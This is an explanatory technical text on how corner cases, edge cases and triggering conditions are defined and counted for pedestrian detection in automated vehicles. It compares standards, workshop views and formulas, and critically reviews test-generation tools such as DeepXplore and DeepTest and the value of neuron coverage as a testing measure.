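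The definition does not require a triggering condition to be rare. A condition that occurs every day qualifies if it leads to hazardous behaviour, and so does a set of conditions that builds up gradually. A condition that causes only an error does not qualify. If the camera software misses a cyclist but the radar detects her and the car gives way, the camera's output was wrong but the car did not behave hazardously. The camera's weakness is still something to investigate, because ISO distinguishes insufficiencies that lead directly to hazardous behaviour from those that do so only in combination with insufficiencies in other parts.

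ISO also uses the term "potential triggering condition" for a condition that engineers suspect but have not confirmed. Before a test, the combination of dusk and a dark coat is a potential triggering condition for the shuttle. It becomes a triggering condition once the engineers establish that it can set off hazardous behaviour. The disputed term "corner case" often covers both stages. The table applies four of the definitions to scenes from the shuttle's town.

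| Scene and result | Corner case, BSI January 2020 | Corner case, BSI October 2020 | Edge case, Koopman, Kane and Black | Triggering condition, ISO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man in a pale shirt on an empty street at noon; detector misses him | No | No | Yes, going by their haze example | Yes, if the miss leads to hazardous driving |
| Woman with an umbrella at dusk in the rain, half behind a van; detector finds her easily | No | Yes | No | No |
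| The same woman; detector misses her | Yes, if the shuttle copes with each condition separately | Yes | Yes, until the designers deal with it | Yes, if the miss leads to hazardous driving |

The standard also sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Area 1 is known and not hazardous, area 2 known and hazardous, area 3 unknown and hazardous, and area 4 unknown and not hazardous. Developers try to shrink areas 2 and 3 by finding unknown hazardous scenarios, which then move to area 2, and changing the vehicle or its operating limits until those scenarios no longer pose an unreasonable risk. A rare combination can fall into any of the four areas. Koopman, Kane and Black's edge cases mostly belong in area 3, which explains why they stop being edge cases when someone finds them.

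Wan (2025) notes in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, a master's thesis from Munich, that no mature method exists for identifying triggering conditions systematically. The scenarios in area 3 also can't be counted directly, so a team can't know what share of them it has found.

Koopman (2020), in *Coverage Driven Metrics*, objects to relying on the standard's approach alone. The essay describes a self-driving test vehicle in Australia that estimated distance by assuming an animal's feet are on the ground, so the estimate failed for a hopping kangaroo. A billion simulated miles would not have exposed the problem if the simulator had no kangaroos. Koopman thinks that covering known cases works well for a system that helps a driver, where catching nine mistakes out of ten is still a gain. A vehicle that drives itself needs a far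 higher success rate, and many individually rare situations can keep it from reaching that rate.

Koopman suggests counting surprises instead, with separate counts for planning, such as a car turning across the shuttle's path, and for perception, such as a yellow shape that might be a person or a loose tarpaulin. When new surprises become very rare, the team will learn little from further driving, but this doesn't show that it has found them all.

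The distinction between potential and confirmed triggering conditions can get lost when others restate it. FAME's *Triggering condition* (2025), an entry in a European online taxonomy, cites ISO 21448 but describes a reaction "possibly leading to a hazardous event". The word "possibly" makes it harder to tell a suspected condition from one confirmed by testing.

### What practitioners meant in 2021

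Engineers from carmakers, research institutes and public bodies discussed the terms at an online workshop on 11 May 2021, organised by ARCADE, an EU-funded project. Kalisvaart, Svanberg and colleagues (2021), in *Proceedings of workshop on Edge cases*, counted between 70 and 80 participants and described the definitions in use as "diverse and not precise". The proceedings, a record of talks and group discussions, show that definitions varied but not how many participants favoured each one.

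The opening presentation, *Introducing edge cases* (Kalisvaart, 2021), gave two definitions. The first was the software engineers' version of the old distinction between one parameter and several, which requires the parameters to trigger a problem. The second came from a slide that plotted scenarios by probability and by complexity or risk. A pedestrian on a crossing was typical traffic, an obstructed view of the crossing made the scene critical, and a cyclist overtaking at the same moment made it an edge case. Under this second definition, a scene qualifies even if the vehicle handles it without a problem.

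Participants also collected written definitions, and *Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (Kalisvaart, 2021) records them. One pair comes from DIN SAE SPEC 91381, a 2019 vocabulary for testing automated vehicles, whose definition of "corner case" is worded almost identically to BSI's from January 2020. A draft by a United Nations working group on validating automated driving defines an edge case as a rare situation that still needs specific design attention, and repeats Koopman, Kane and Black's examples of a unique road sign and an unexpected animal. The notes also mention UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, in connection with Koopman, Kane and Black's definition. Both traditions had thus reached official documents, and the workshop's organisers recommended further work on common terms.

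Much of the discussion concerned whether an edge case is a property of the road or of the vehicle. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick argued that a scenario may be an edge case for one system and not for another, depending on the system's design, and therefore preferred the word "scenario". Others made the same point about sensors, since a scene that is difficult for lidar may be easy for radar. Participants in one group doubted that anyone could draw up a complete, fixed list of edge cases, because even a change in the training data alters which scenes cause problems.

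AustriaTech, which advises companies that want to test automated vehicles on Austrian roads, proposed a standard catalogue of edge cases that every applicant would have to pass in simulation and on proving grounds. Its speaker could not say how many cases the catalogue would contain, only "as few as possible but as many as necessary". Participants broadly agreed that a shared library would benefit everyone, but the organisers concluded that each vehicle model's sensitivity to the cases should stay confidential. This would in effect separate the two main meanings of "corner case", because companies would share descriptions of situations but keep the list of failures to themselves.

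Christian Neurohr of the German research institute OFFIS presented evidence about combinations of factors from a database of accidents involving human drivers. His project had analysed more than 12,000 of these accidents, most of which had four or more influencing factors. About 55 per cent had between four and seven. The participants then debated whether to call such combinations edge cases or corner cases. The figures support testing conditions together, but they don't show that the combinations were rare or caused the accidents. An uneventful drive on a wet evening may involve just as many factors, and the analysis may not have graded how much each factor contributed to an accident.

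Benoit Vanholme, who worked on testing at BMW, described a way to build edge cases by combining factors that are difficult for the system, then weighing how often the result occurs, how severe it could be and how well the system can control it. He also listed questions engineers would have to answer before relying on the method, including whether dangerous defects come from specific factors or occur more or less at random, and whether a vehicle that behaves safely in edge cases, such as rain at dusk, will also behave safely in easier ones, such as daylight at noon.

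## Mathematical definitions and what each one counts

Vanholme suggested weighing how often a situation occurs against how severe it could be, which requires a definition engineers can calculate with. At least four published definitions bear on the dispute. Two define the term "corner case" itself, one by expected loss and the other by the density of the training data. The third is a formula for errors, from research on monitoring neural networks, and the fourth is a formula for failures and their probability, from research on testing in simulators.

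### Everything the model gets wrong

The simplest formula matches the error-based definition. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model as the set of inputs for which its output is correct:

D_f = {x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x)}

X is the set of all possible inputs for the task, such as every image the shuttle's camera could record, and x is one of them. f is the trained network, and f(x) is its output for x. Ω is an oracle that returns the true answer. An input outside D_f is out-of-model-scope, meaning the network gets it wrong. The man in the pale shirt at noon is outside the scope of the shuttle's detector, but the woman with the umbrella is inside it if the detector finds her.

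Guérin and colleagues wanted a target for runtime monitors, which reject a network's unsafe outputs while the system is running. The perfect monitor returns 1 for every input outside D_f and 0 for every input inside it. A monitor on the road can only estimate which inputs are out of scope because it doesn't have the true answer, Ω(x), and a vehicle that had it would not need the network. Testers can work out which inputs were out of scope afterwards, from labelled images.

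The formula contains no threshold, which suits a classifier choosing between "cat" and "dog". A pedestrian detector returns boxes, so testers also need a rule for matching them to real pedestrians, such as the shuttle's half-overlap rule. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, compared three detection systems and matched a detected object with a real one if their centres were within 2 metres. They point out that under this rule an object detected 2.1 metres from its true position counts as missed, even though a real planner could handle the offset.

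All three systems also used the same minimum detection score, 0.1. A score of 0.1 does not mean the same thing in each system, so each had a different balance between missed objects and phantom ones. The number of out-of-scope inputs therefore depends on two settings that are not in the formula.

The oracle can be uncertain too. Guérin and colleagues show a photograph of a dog, brightened so heavily that they ask whether it should still be labelled "dog". The same question arises for the shuttle in thick fog. A detector that reports an empty road when fog hides a pedestrian is wrong if Ω holds the true positions from a simulator, but right if Ω holds what a person could mark in the image.

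The formula does not distinguish a missed pedestrian 10 metres ahead from one on the far pavement, or a daily error from one that happens once a decade. Each of the other three definitions adds something to address this.

### Expected loss weighted by relevance

One of them gives each possible error a weight. An input x is a corner case if

min over ŷ of ∫ w(x, y, c) · l(y, ŷ) · p(y | x) dy > τ

In this formula, y is a possible true answer and ŷ is an answer the system could give. The loss l(y, ŷ) measures how bad the answer ŷ is when the truth is y, for example 0 if they agree and 1 if they don't. The probability p(y | x) is the chance that y is the truth, given the image x. The weight w depends on the image, the truth and the context c, which can include the distance to an object or the weather. The integral adds up the weighted losses over all possible true answers, and for a short list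 of classes it is an ordinary sum. "Min" selects the answer with the smallest expected loss, and τ is a threshold that the user chooses.

Suppose the only possible answers are "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and every error has a loss and a weight of 1. If q is the probability that there is a pedestrian in front of the shuttle, "no pedestrian" has an expected loss of q and "pedestrian" has an expected loss of 1 − q. If τ is 0.1, a frame is a corner case when q lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The formula therefore counts frames on which the probabilities leave doubt about whether a pedestrian is there, whether or not the detector's answer is right.

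If p(y | x) were the true probability, a tester could learn nothing about the detector from the formula. A woman in plain view would have a q of 1 and an expected loss of zero, however often the detector missed her. Only inherently ambiguous scenes, such as a shape in the fog that could be a person or a post, would exceed the threshold, and retraining the detector would not change that.

The definition's proponents describe corner cases as relevant inputs on which the prediction is highly uncertain and for which more training examples should improve the model. Finding these inputs requires probabilities from the model itself. The list of corner cases therefore changes with the model, and a case drops off the list when extra examples make the model more certain. A vehicle can also calculate the score on the road without ground truth.

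### Confident errors and calibration

A score based on the model's own probabilities can miss errors that the model makes with high confidence. Suppose the shuttle's detector assigns a pedestrian probability of 0.02 to the frame with the woman in the dark coat. It outputs "no pedestrian", with an expected loss of 0.02. This is below the threshold of 0.1, so the frame counts as common data even though the detector missed a person on the road.

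Weights help up to a point. If a missed pedestrian has ten times the weight of a false alarm, the expected loss of "no pedestrian" rises to 0.2 and the frame becomes a corner case. But so does every empty street where the detector gives the same 0.02 probability of a pedestrian. And if the detector had put the probability at 0.002 in the original frame, the weighted loss would be 0.02 and the frame would again not count as a corner case.

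The proponents acknowledge that an uncalibrated network's confidence mostly doesn't match how often it is right, and they recommend calibrating the network before using the formula. In a calibrated network, the two match, so about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. One calibration method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a single number T before turning them into probabilities. Developers choose T so that the probabilities fit a validation set. With T = 2, the detector's 0.02 becomes 0.125, which puts the woman's frame over the threshold.

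This works well for a network that is overconfident by about the same amount everywhere. However, with two possible answers, temperature scaling doesn't change how frames rank by uncertainty. Every empty street with a score of 0.02 also rises to 0.125. With equal weights, a tester could get the same list of corner cases from the unscaled probabilities by lowering τ from 0.1 to about 0.012.

Even a perfectly calibrated detector makes confident errors. If it gives a probability of 0.02 to 100,000 frames, about 2,000 of them contain a pedestrian, and with equal weights all 2,000 fall below the threshold of 0.1. Calibration is also an average over the validation data. The proponents concede that it is useless if the data on the road have a different distribution, which is a particular worry for rare conditions. If the validation set contains only a few people with umbrellas at dusk, the detector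 can be badly overconfident about them with almost no effect on the average.

A tester with labelled images can avoid the problem by calculating the weighted loss of the detector's actual output, so that a confident miss receives its full loss. But this method requires ground truth again, and it turns the definition into a graded version of the model-scope one.

### Choosing the weights and the threshold

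Schmidt and colleagues object that the relevance weights are ambiguous. These weights strongly affect which inputs count as corner cases. In the proponents' toy problem, which has two classes and two measurements for each input, the unweighted expected loss is high all along the boundary between the classes. The proponents regard only some of those inputs as corner cases, and they use the weight function to select the region that matters to them.

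Tying weights to a physical quantity can make them less arbitrary. For each missed object, Kaul and colleagues calculate the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment during the miss. For a stationary object ahead, the required deceleration is v² / (2(R − v·t)), where v is the car's speed, R is the distance to the object and t is the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, the shuttle would have to brake at 6.1 metres per second squared to stop before reaching the woman 20 metres ahead, or at 2.1 if she were 50 metres ahead. On their scale, anything above 6 is "imminent" and 2 to 4 is "moderate".

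Phantom objects get a separate score, the total speed the car would lose by braking for something that isn't there. A phantom that causes gentle braking for many seconds can therefore score higher than one that causes hard braking for a moment.

People still have to set the limits. Kaul and colleagues class a miss as critical at 4 metres per second squared or more, and a phantom as critical at a speed loss of 2.5 metres per second or more. Between 65 and 93 per cent of errors fall below these thresholds, depending on the system and dataset.

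The choice of collision check made a larger difference, though it is less visible. An object is scored only if it could collide with the car. The main check allows both to speed up, brake or swerve within set limits, and it ignores lanes. On nuScenes, a public driving dataset, it left 2,946 critical misses across the three systems. A stricter check, which projects each vehicle along a single predicted path, left 47.

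The main check is clearly too broad, since about 90 per cent of the critical missed cars were off the vehicle's path. But the stricter check can leave out a collision that a later manoeuvre would make possible. The number of relevant errors thus changed by a factor of about 60, although the detectors and their outputs stayed the same.

Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, derive weights from simulated consequences instead. They write ρ(s, ε) for the risk of making the perception error ε when the vehicle and its surroundings are in state s. To calculate it, they look at the possible futures that follow the error and average the costs of the worst ones. The weight of a state is

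w(s) = max over ε of ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0)

This is the risk of the worst possible error minus the risk of no error. If a crash is inevitable whatever the vehicle perceives, the two risks are nearly equal, so the state gets little weight.

The method also accounts for the direction of an error. In the running example, a controller uses camera images to keep a pendulum upright. When the pendulum leans by 0.2 radians, overestimating the lean by 0.2 is less risky than underestimating it by the same amount, because the underestimate makes the pendulum seem upright and the controller does nothing. A standard squared-error loss would treat the two mistakes as equal. For the shuttle, placing a pedestrian 5 metres too far away is likewise usually worse than placing her 5 metres too near.

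In a simulated aircraft collision-avoidance system, this approach reduced collision risk by up to 37 per cent compared with ordinary training. Engineers still have to decide how heavily to penalise each outcome, what share of bad futures to average, and how to model the errors that the perception system is likely to make. They make these assumptions instead of choosing the weights directly, and the assumptions are easier to inspect.

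### Near-zero density in the training data

Schmidt and colleagues leave errors out of their formula. For them, a new input x̃ with the true label ỹ is a corner case if and only if

P_D(x̃, ỹ) ≈ 0

D is the set of labelled recordings the developers used for training, and P_D is the distribution of inputs and labels in that set. The input x̃ is a sensor's recording of the scene, not the scene itself. A pedestrian at night could therefore be a corner case for a camera whose training footage was all shot in daylight, but not for a lidar, which supplies its own light.

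They then define two kinds of corner case. A semantic corner case has unfamiliar content in an otherwise familiar image. The label is almost absent from the training data, P_D(ỹ) ≈ 0, and so is the part of the image that shows the object. The image as a whole still has a probability above zero. In a covariate corner case, the whole image is unfamiliar, P_D(x̃) ≈ 0, but the label is known, P_D(ỹ) > 0. For a model trained only on clear-weather city images without aeroplanes, an aeroplane on the road would be a semantic corner case, and a foggy street would be a covariate one. An aeroplane in fog would combine the two.

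The semantic formula is hard to take literally. An image can't be more probable than one of its parts, because every training image that matches the whole also matches the part. If no training image contains anything like the aeroplane, none can match the whole image. The formula makes sense only if "the image as a whole" means its general appearance, such as the lighting and the weather.

Schmidt and colleagues intend the semantic kind of corner case to include unfamiliar versions of known categories. A pedestrian carrying a mattress is one, but because the label "pedestrian" is common, she satisfies the formula only if the developers have a separate label for people carrying mattresses.

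Applying "≈ 0" also requires deciding how similar an image must be to count as covered. Camera images practically never repeat pixel for pixel, so a strict count would make nearly every new image a corner case. Guérin and colleagues describe a similar problem with the term "out-of-distribution", which means drawn from a different distribution than the training data. They cite research showing that even ordinary test images lie outside the region spanned by the training images, and conclude that only the training images are unambiguously inside the distribution.

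Schmidt and colleagues measure similarity with a trained network. They pass each image through its encoder, the part that turns the image into lists of numbers, and average those numbers over the image. In one version, the score is the negative squared distance to the 50th-closest training image, and a threshold separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The definition doesn't mention a model, but this measurement depends on one, so two networks trained on the same footage could place the same image at different distances. The calculation also omits the label, so the score needs no ground truth for the new image.

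Guérin and colleagues suggest a less ambiguous rule, under which a set of images is out-of-distribution if the network's accuracy on it falls below a limit the user sets. The rule applies only to sets, so it can't classify a single image. It also depends on the network's errors, so it is of little use for defining unusual data independently of them.

Retraining removes a corner case under this definition only if the developers add data, which can include artificial alterations such as simulated fog. A team can therefore eliminate a corner case without correcting the error. If the shuttle's developers add 500 images of people at dusk and the detector still misses the woman in the dark coat, she is no longer a corner case by density but is still out-of-model-scope. One network that Guérin and colleagues used even misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images.

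Schmidt and colleagues found that light fog, a small change, was hard to detect as unusual under this definition. They explain that its density in the training data is not close to zero. They regard it as less critical because it lowered their models' accuracy only slightly. But a slight drop in accuracy can produce many errors if the condition is common.

### Failures weighted by their probability

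Researchers who validate aircraft and vehicles in simulation usually start from failures and then ask how likely they are. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes a test as a sequence x of disturbances, which are the things a tester can vary. For the shuttle, these could be when a pedestrian steps off the kerb, how fast she walks and the noise in the camera image. Running the test in the simulator produces a sequence of states, g(x). A failure is any x for which g(x) violates a safety property ψ, such as "the vehicle never hits a pedestrian".

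The survey separates three tasks. Falsification looks for any failure at all, however unlikely. The second task is to find the most likely failure:

x* = arg max p(x), among all x for which g(x) violates ψ

Here p(x) is the probability, or for continuous quantities the probability density, of the disturbances in the real environment, and "arg max" selects the x for which it is largest. The third task is to estimate the total probability of failure:

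P_fail = E(1{g(x) violates ψ})

The expression in braces is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and E is its average over disturbances drawn from p. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) also treats falsification and estimating failure probability as techniques of failure analysis.

If ψ is about collisions, the method doesn't count wrong outputs that have no dangerous consequences, as with ISO's triggering conditions. To count perception errors themselves, a tester can choose a stricter ψ, for example that the detector must find every pedestrian within 30 metres.

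The probabilities p(x) come from experts or data and can be wrong. They also change if the town moves its shuttle to a foggier route, so P_fail can rise even though the software is the same.

The three tasks can also lead a team to different scenes. A search for the most likely failure often minimises a combined score, c(x) − λp(x). The cost c(x) might be the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian, so a low value means danger. The user chooses λ, which sets how much the search favours likely disturbances. The Stanford AI Lab explains that a more exact score would switch to −p(x) as soon as a test ends in failure, but that the combined score may be easier to optimise. The search may return a crash that would hardly ever happen if λ is too small, or a common scene in which nothing goes wrong if it is too large.

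Such a search also returns only one scene. According to *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023), falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most extreme or the most likely one, so they don't capture the full range of failures. A team that fixes the most likely failure doesn't know how much of P_fail remains.

Estimating the total is slow when failures are rare. Suppose a combination of conditions occurs in one frame in 10,000 and the detector makes an error in a fifth of those frames. A random sample of 1,000 frames has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing the combination at all. Importance sampling draws the rare conditions more often and then corrects for the extra draws. If half of 1,000 simulated frames show the combination, about 100 errors are expected. The combination is now 5,000 times as common as on the road, so each error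 counts as one five-thousandth of an error, which gives the correct estimate of 20 errors per million frames.

Corso and colleagues also describe a stopping rule that lets a team finish testing once it is confident that P_fail is below an acceptable limit p₀. The number of runs needed depends partly on the statistical method. If p₀ is one in 10,000 and the team wants 95 per cent confidence, a general bound in the survey requires about 184 million independent runs without a failure, while the usual binomial calculation requires about 30,000.

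| Definition | Does it need ground truth? | Does it change with the model? | What removes a case? | What do people have to set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the model's scope | Yes | Yes | A model that gets the input right | The rule for matching outputs to labels |
| Weighted expected loss above τ | No, if the probabilities come from the model | Yes, if the probabilities come from the model | A surer model or a lower weight | The loss, the weights and τ |
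| Near-zero training density | The formula uses the label, but the practical score does not | The formula does not, but the practical score does | More data of the same kind | The measure of similarity and the cut-off |
| Failure weighted by probability | Yes, to check ψ, though a simulator can supply it | Yes | A system that no longer fails there | ψ, p(x) and the limit p₀ |

### A million frames

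An invented example shows how far the counts can differ. The shuttle records a million frames. Light haze affects 50,000 of them, and the detector misses a pedestrian in 50 of those (0.1 per cent). A rare combination of dusk, rain, an umbrella and a parked van appears in another 100 frames, and the detector misses a pedestrian in 20 of those (20 per cent). In this example, the detector makes no mistakes in the other 949,900 frames, the training data cover those frames well, and each frame is a separate test.

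| Definition and assumption | Haze | Rare combination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the model's scope | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Combination-based, with "rare" meaning under one frame in 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Expected loss above 0.01, with equal weights and a model that estimates its error rate correctly in each condition | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, with a model that puts its chance of error at 0.1 per cent everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
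| Near-zero density, with haze in the training data but not the combination | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Near-zero density, with neither in the training data | 50,000 | 100 | 50,100 |
| Failure probability, with a miss as the failure | 50 in a million | 20 in a million | 70 in a million |

Three of the rows give the same 100 frames, which include 80 that the detector handles correctly and leave out 50 of its 70 misses. These frames would still be a good place to look for errors, since a frame from the rare combination is 200 times as likely to contain a miss as a frame with haze. A team that wants to find a failure quickly should stage the combination, but it should start with the haze if it wants to reduce the number of pedestrians the shuttle misses in a year, because haze causes 2.5 times as many misses as the combination.

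The total failure probability can hide how often the detector fails on the combination. At 70 failures per million frames, the detector would meet a limit of one failure in 10,000 frames, even though it misses someone in one in five frames with the combination.

The most likely failure depends on how the team groups the frames. Each of the 70 misses occurred once in a million frames, so none is more likely than another until the team groups them. If the team groups them by condition, haze is the most likely failure, with 50 misses. But if the team also divides the haze frames by the colour of the pedestrian's clothing and finds five misses in each of ten colours, the rare combination becomes the most likely failure, with 20.

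Weights can also reverse the order. Suppose people in the rare combination tend to be closer to the shuttle, so the team gives each miss there five times the weight of a miss in haze. The combination then scores 20 × 5 = 100 and the haze scores 50, so the team fixes the combination first.

Any weight above 2.5 ranks the combination above the haze. If the people in the combination were typically 20 metres away and those in the haze 50 metres away, weights proportional to Kaul and colleagues' braking figures would give a ratio of about 2.9, which is just enough. A team that chose a weight of 2 would still rank the haze first, using the same detector and the same million frames.

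## Experiments that search for wrong outputs

Under the error-based definition, a tester has to run the model to find a corner case, so a search is a natural method. A program alters an image, runs the model on the result and keeps the altered image if the output is wrong. Since the program can alter thousands of images in an hour, it needs an automated test oracle to judge the outputs.

Two programs from 2017, DeepXplore and DeepTest, offered oracles, or ways to judge whether an output is wrong. Much of the later research builds on them or criticizes them. DeepXplore compares the outputs of several networks, while DeepTest compares the output for an altered image with the right answer for the original. On driving data, both teams tested networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering angle. Their corner cases are therefore wrong steering angles rather than missed pedestrians,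 although the same methods could be adapted to a detector.

### DeepXplore and disagreement between networks

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) identifies wrong outputs by adapting differential testing, in which programmers give the same input to several programs that should behave alike and compare the outputs. If two networks steer left and a third steers right on the same image, DeepXplore counts an error without needing a label for the image.

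The search starts from a seed, an unlabelled image that every network puts in the same class, c. DeepXplore picks one network, j, at random and tries to push it out of that class while the others stay in it. To do this, it changes the image x so as to increase

(sum over k ≠ j of F_k(x)[c]) − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x)

F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c. The first two parts reward disagreement. In the last part, f_n(x) is the output of a neuron (a unit of the network) that no test image has activated so far. The user sets the balance between the parts by choosing λ₁ and λ₂.

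Suppose three pedestrian detectors give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 that an image shows a pedestrian, and DeepXplore has picked the third. With λ₁ = 1 and the last part left out, the objective is 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.7 = 1.0. If darkening the image slightly changes the probabilities to 0.85, 0.75 and 0.4, the objective rises to 0.85 + 0.75 − 0.4 = 1.2. The third detector no longer reports a pedestrian while the other two still do, so the program saves the image.

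DeepXplore finds such changes by gradient ascent. It adjusts the image and, unlike training, keeps the networks' weights fixed. It calculates how the objective would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, changes the pixel values slightly in the direction that increases the objective, and repeats this until the networks disagree.

Without further limits, the result could look like noise, so Pei and colleagues restrict the changes. In one setting, the program can only make every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount. In another, it can alter the pixels inside a single rectangle, as if something blocked part of the lens. In a third, it can add small black patches that represent dirt.

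DeepXplore was tested on 15 networks, three for each of five datasets: handwritten digits, everyday photographs, road video, PDF files and Android apps. From 2,000 seeds, it found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each driving network, and between 827 and 1,968 for each digit network. On average, it took less than a second per image on a laptop. In the best-known example, a network steers left on a road scene but right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

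These counts are a poor measure of how many separate weaknesses the networks have. Pei and colleagues point out that tiny changes to one image can produce many more disagreements with the same underlying cause, so they added the part of the objective that rewards newly activated neurons. In three runs on digits, it raised the diversity of the images by 7 to 30 per cent and lowered the number of disagreements by 10 to 14 per cent. However, they measured diversity as the average pixel distance between an altered image and its seed, so greater diversity means that the program changed the images more, but not necessarily that it found different kinds of failure.

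The researchers added 100 of the generated digits to the 60,000 training images and retrained three digit-recognition networks for five more passes through the data. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3 per cent more than when they added the same number of random images or adversarial images, which are altered to mislead a network. They labelled each new digit by majority vote of the networks, so no manual labelling was needed.

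DeepXplore looks for disagreements between networks, so it can't find a mistake that they all make. Pei and colleagues considered this a minor problem because most networks are built and trained independently. But their own three driving networks were variants of one Nvidia design and learned from the same recordings. If three pedestrian detectors had all learned from footage with no dusk scenes, they could all miss a woman in a dark coat at dusk, and DeepXplore would not detect the error.

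Labeling images by majority vote can also make a detector worse. If two of the three detectors miss a pedestrian and the third finds her, DeepXplore correctly saves the image, but the vote labels it "no pedestrian". Retraining on that label would teach the third detector to miss her too.

### DeepTest and its tolerance

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), two of whom had also developed DeepXplore, built DeepTest to test one network at a time. They ran it on Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had come second, third and sixth in a public steering contest.

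DeepTest changes images to roughly imitate real conditions. It can alter an image's brightness or contrast, add fog or rain with Photoshop filters, or blur, shift, scale, shear or rotate the image. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the program searches greedily. It applies two random changes to a seed image, each with a random strength. If the result activates neurons that no earlier image activated, the program keeps it, uses it as a new starting point and tries the successful changes again. After a set number of failures, it moves on to another image.

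From 100 seeds, this search produced 254 images for the part of Chauffeur that processes single frames, and raised the share of activated neurons from 46 to 88 per cent. For one part of Rambo, the seeds alone had activated 97 per cent, which left almost no room for improvement. The search covers combinations of image changes only to the extent that they affect the neurons, so it does not provide t-way coverage of driving conditions.

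The oracle is a metamorphic relation: fog or a small shift of the image should hardly change the steering angle. Demanding exactly the same angle would produce many false alarms, since a car can follow a road safely at slightly different angles. Tian and colleagues therefore accept the output for an altered image if

(θ̂ − θ_t)² ≤ λ · MSE_orig

Here θ̂ is the human label for the original image, θ_t is the network's angle for the altered one, and MSE_orig is the network's mean squared error on the original images. A less accurate network therefore gets a wider tolerance. DeepTest still needs ground truth, because the formula uses the human label, but it reuses one label for many altered copies of an image.

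Tian and colleagues used λ = 5 for their main results, which gives a wide tolerance. They scale steering angles so that the maximum, 25 degrees, equals 1. If Chauffeur's error of 0.06 is on that scale, the relation accepts any squared error up to 0.3, which corresponds to almost 14 degrees. The number of errors reported also depends largely on λ, as their combined counts for the three networks show. The second column includes only the simple changes that passed a filter.

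| λ | Simple changes | Fog | Rain | Guided combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

The row for λ = 5 adds up to 6,339 errors. Almost two thirds of them, 4,112, come from Rambo in fog, while the other two networks together made only 336 errors in fog. Rambo may have one serious weakness, or it may react badly to something about the Photoshop filter that real fog lacks, and it is impossible to tell which from the count.

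The filter removes a simple change, at a given strength, if it raises a network's average error too much. Tian and colleagues introduced it because some changes, such as a strong rotation, can alter the correct steering angle. But it also removes a change that leaves the correct angle the same if the network handles that change badly on most images. If a slight drop in brightness caused large errors on nearly every image, the filter could discard the kind of failure testers most want to find.

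Tian and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.41 on the images that violate the relation, against 0.035 on the originals. Given how the angles are scaled, these figures correspond to typical errors of about 16 and 5 degrees. The program selected the first group for having large errors, so the contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. The flagged outputs were far from the human labels, but the comparison doesn't show that those labels were still right for the altered images.

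The DeepTest team looked through the reported errors and agreed that 130, about 2 per cent, were false positives. The rate was 8 per cent for simple changes and below 1 per cent for fog. The team describes this inspection as subjective and approximate. It also covered only images that DeepTest had flagged, so it couldn't reveal dangerous outputs within the 14-degree tolerance.

They then retrained Epoch on two thirds of a set of foggy and rainy copies and tested it on the rest. Its error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, but only from 0.10 to 0.09 on unaltered images. The same filters produced the training and test images, so the network clearly learned to cope with those filters, but the experiment didn't test whether it would also steer better in real rain.

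### Does activating more neurons find more faults?

Both programs favour test images that increase neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test image activates above a threshold. Pei and colleagues proposed it as a replacement for code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. Code coverage is useless for a neural network because nearly every image passes through the same code. Ten random inputs ran all the code of each of the 15 networks but activated at most 34 per cent of any network's neurons at a threshold of 0.75.

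Full neuron coverage is easy to reach. Starting from 12 seeds, DeepXplore took 10 to 12 seconds to activate every neuron outside the fully connected layers of a driving network. A team that stopped testing at full coverage could therefore finish without testing any scenes with bicycles.

Early evidence that coverage reflects behaviour was mixed. Tian and colleagues compared the coverage of each image with the network's steering angle and found a rank correlation of 0.78 for Epoch, but only about −0.1 for Chauffeur and Rambo. The last two correlations are very weak, though the paper 
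counts all three as support because each was statistically significant. The comparison also concerns steering angles, not steering errors.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) directly tested the link between neuron coverage and errors in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified two standard attacks by adding a term that spreads activity more evenly across the neurons. By varying the weight of this term, they generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, with different levels of coverage. Two of the eight networks they tested were for steering.

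The suites with more coverage did not consistently contain more errors, as they should have if coverage were a good guide. Of 64 correlations between coverage and errors, one for each combination of network, attack and coverage threshold, only two were positive and strong (at least 0.7), and 33 were negative. As the weight of the extra term rose from zero to 100,000, the average share of images that misled the network fell from 65 to 35 per cent.

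This fall is partly expected, because a search with two goals usually does worse on the first than a search with only that goal. The experiment therefore counts only against using coverage to steer a search for errors, as DeepXplore and DeepTest do, and doesn't show that coverage is worthless for comparing sets of ordinary photographs. Harel-Canada and colleagues draw a similarly limited conclusion.

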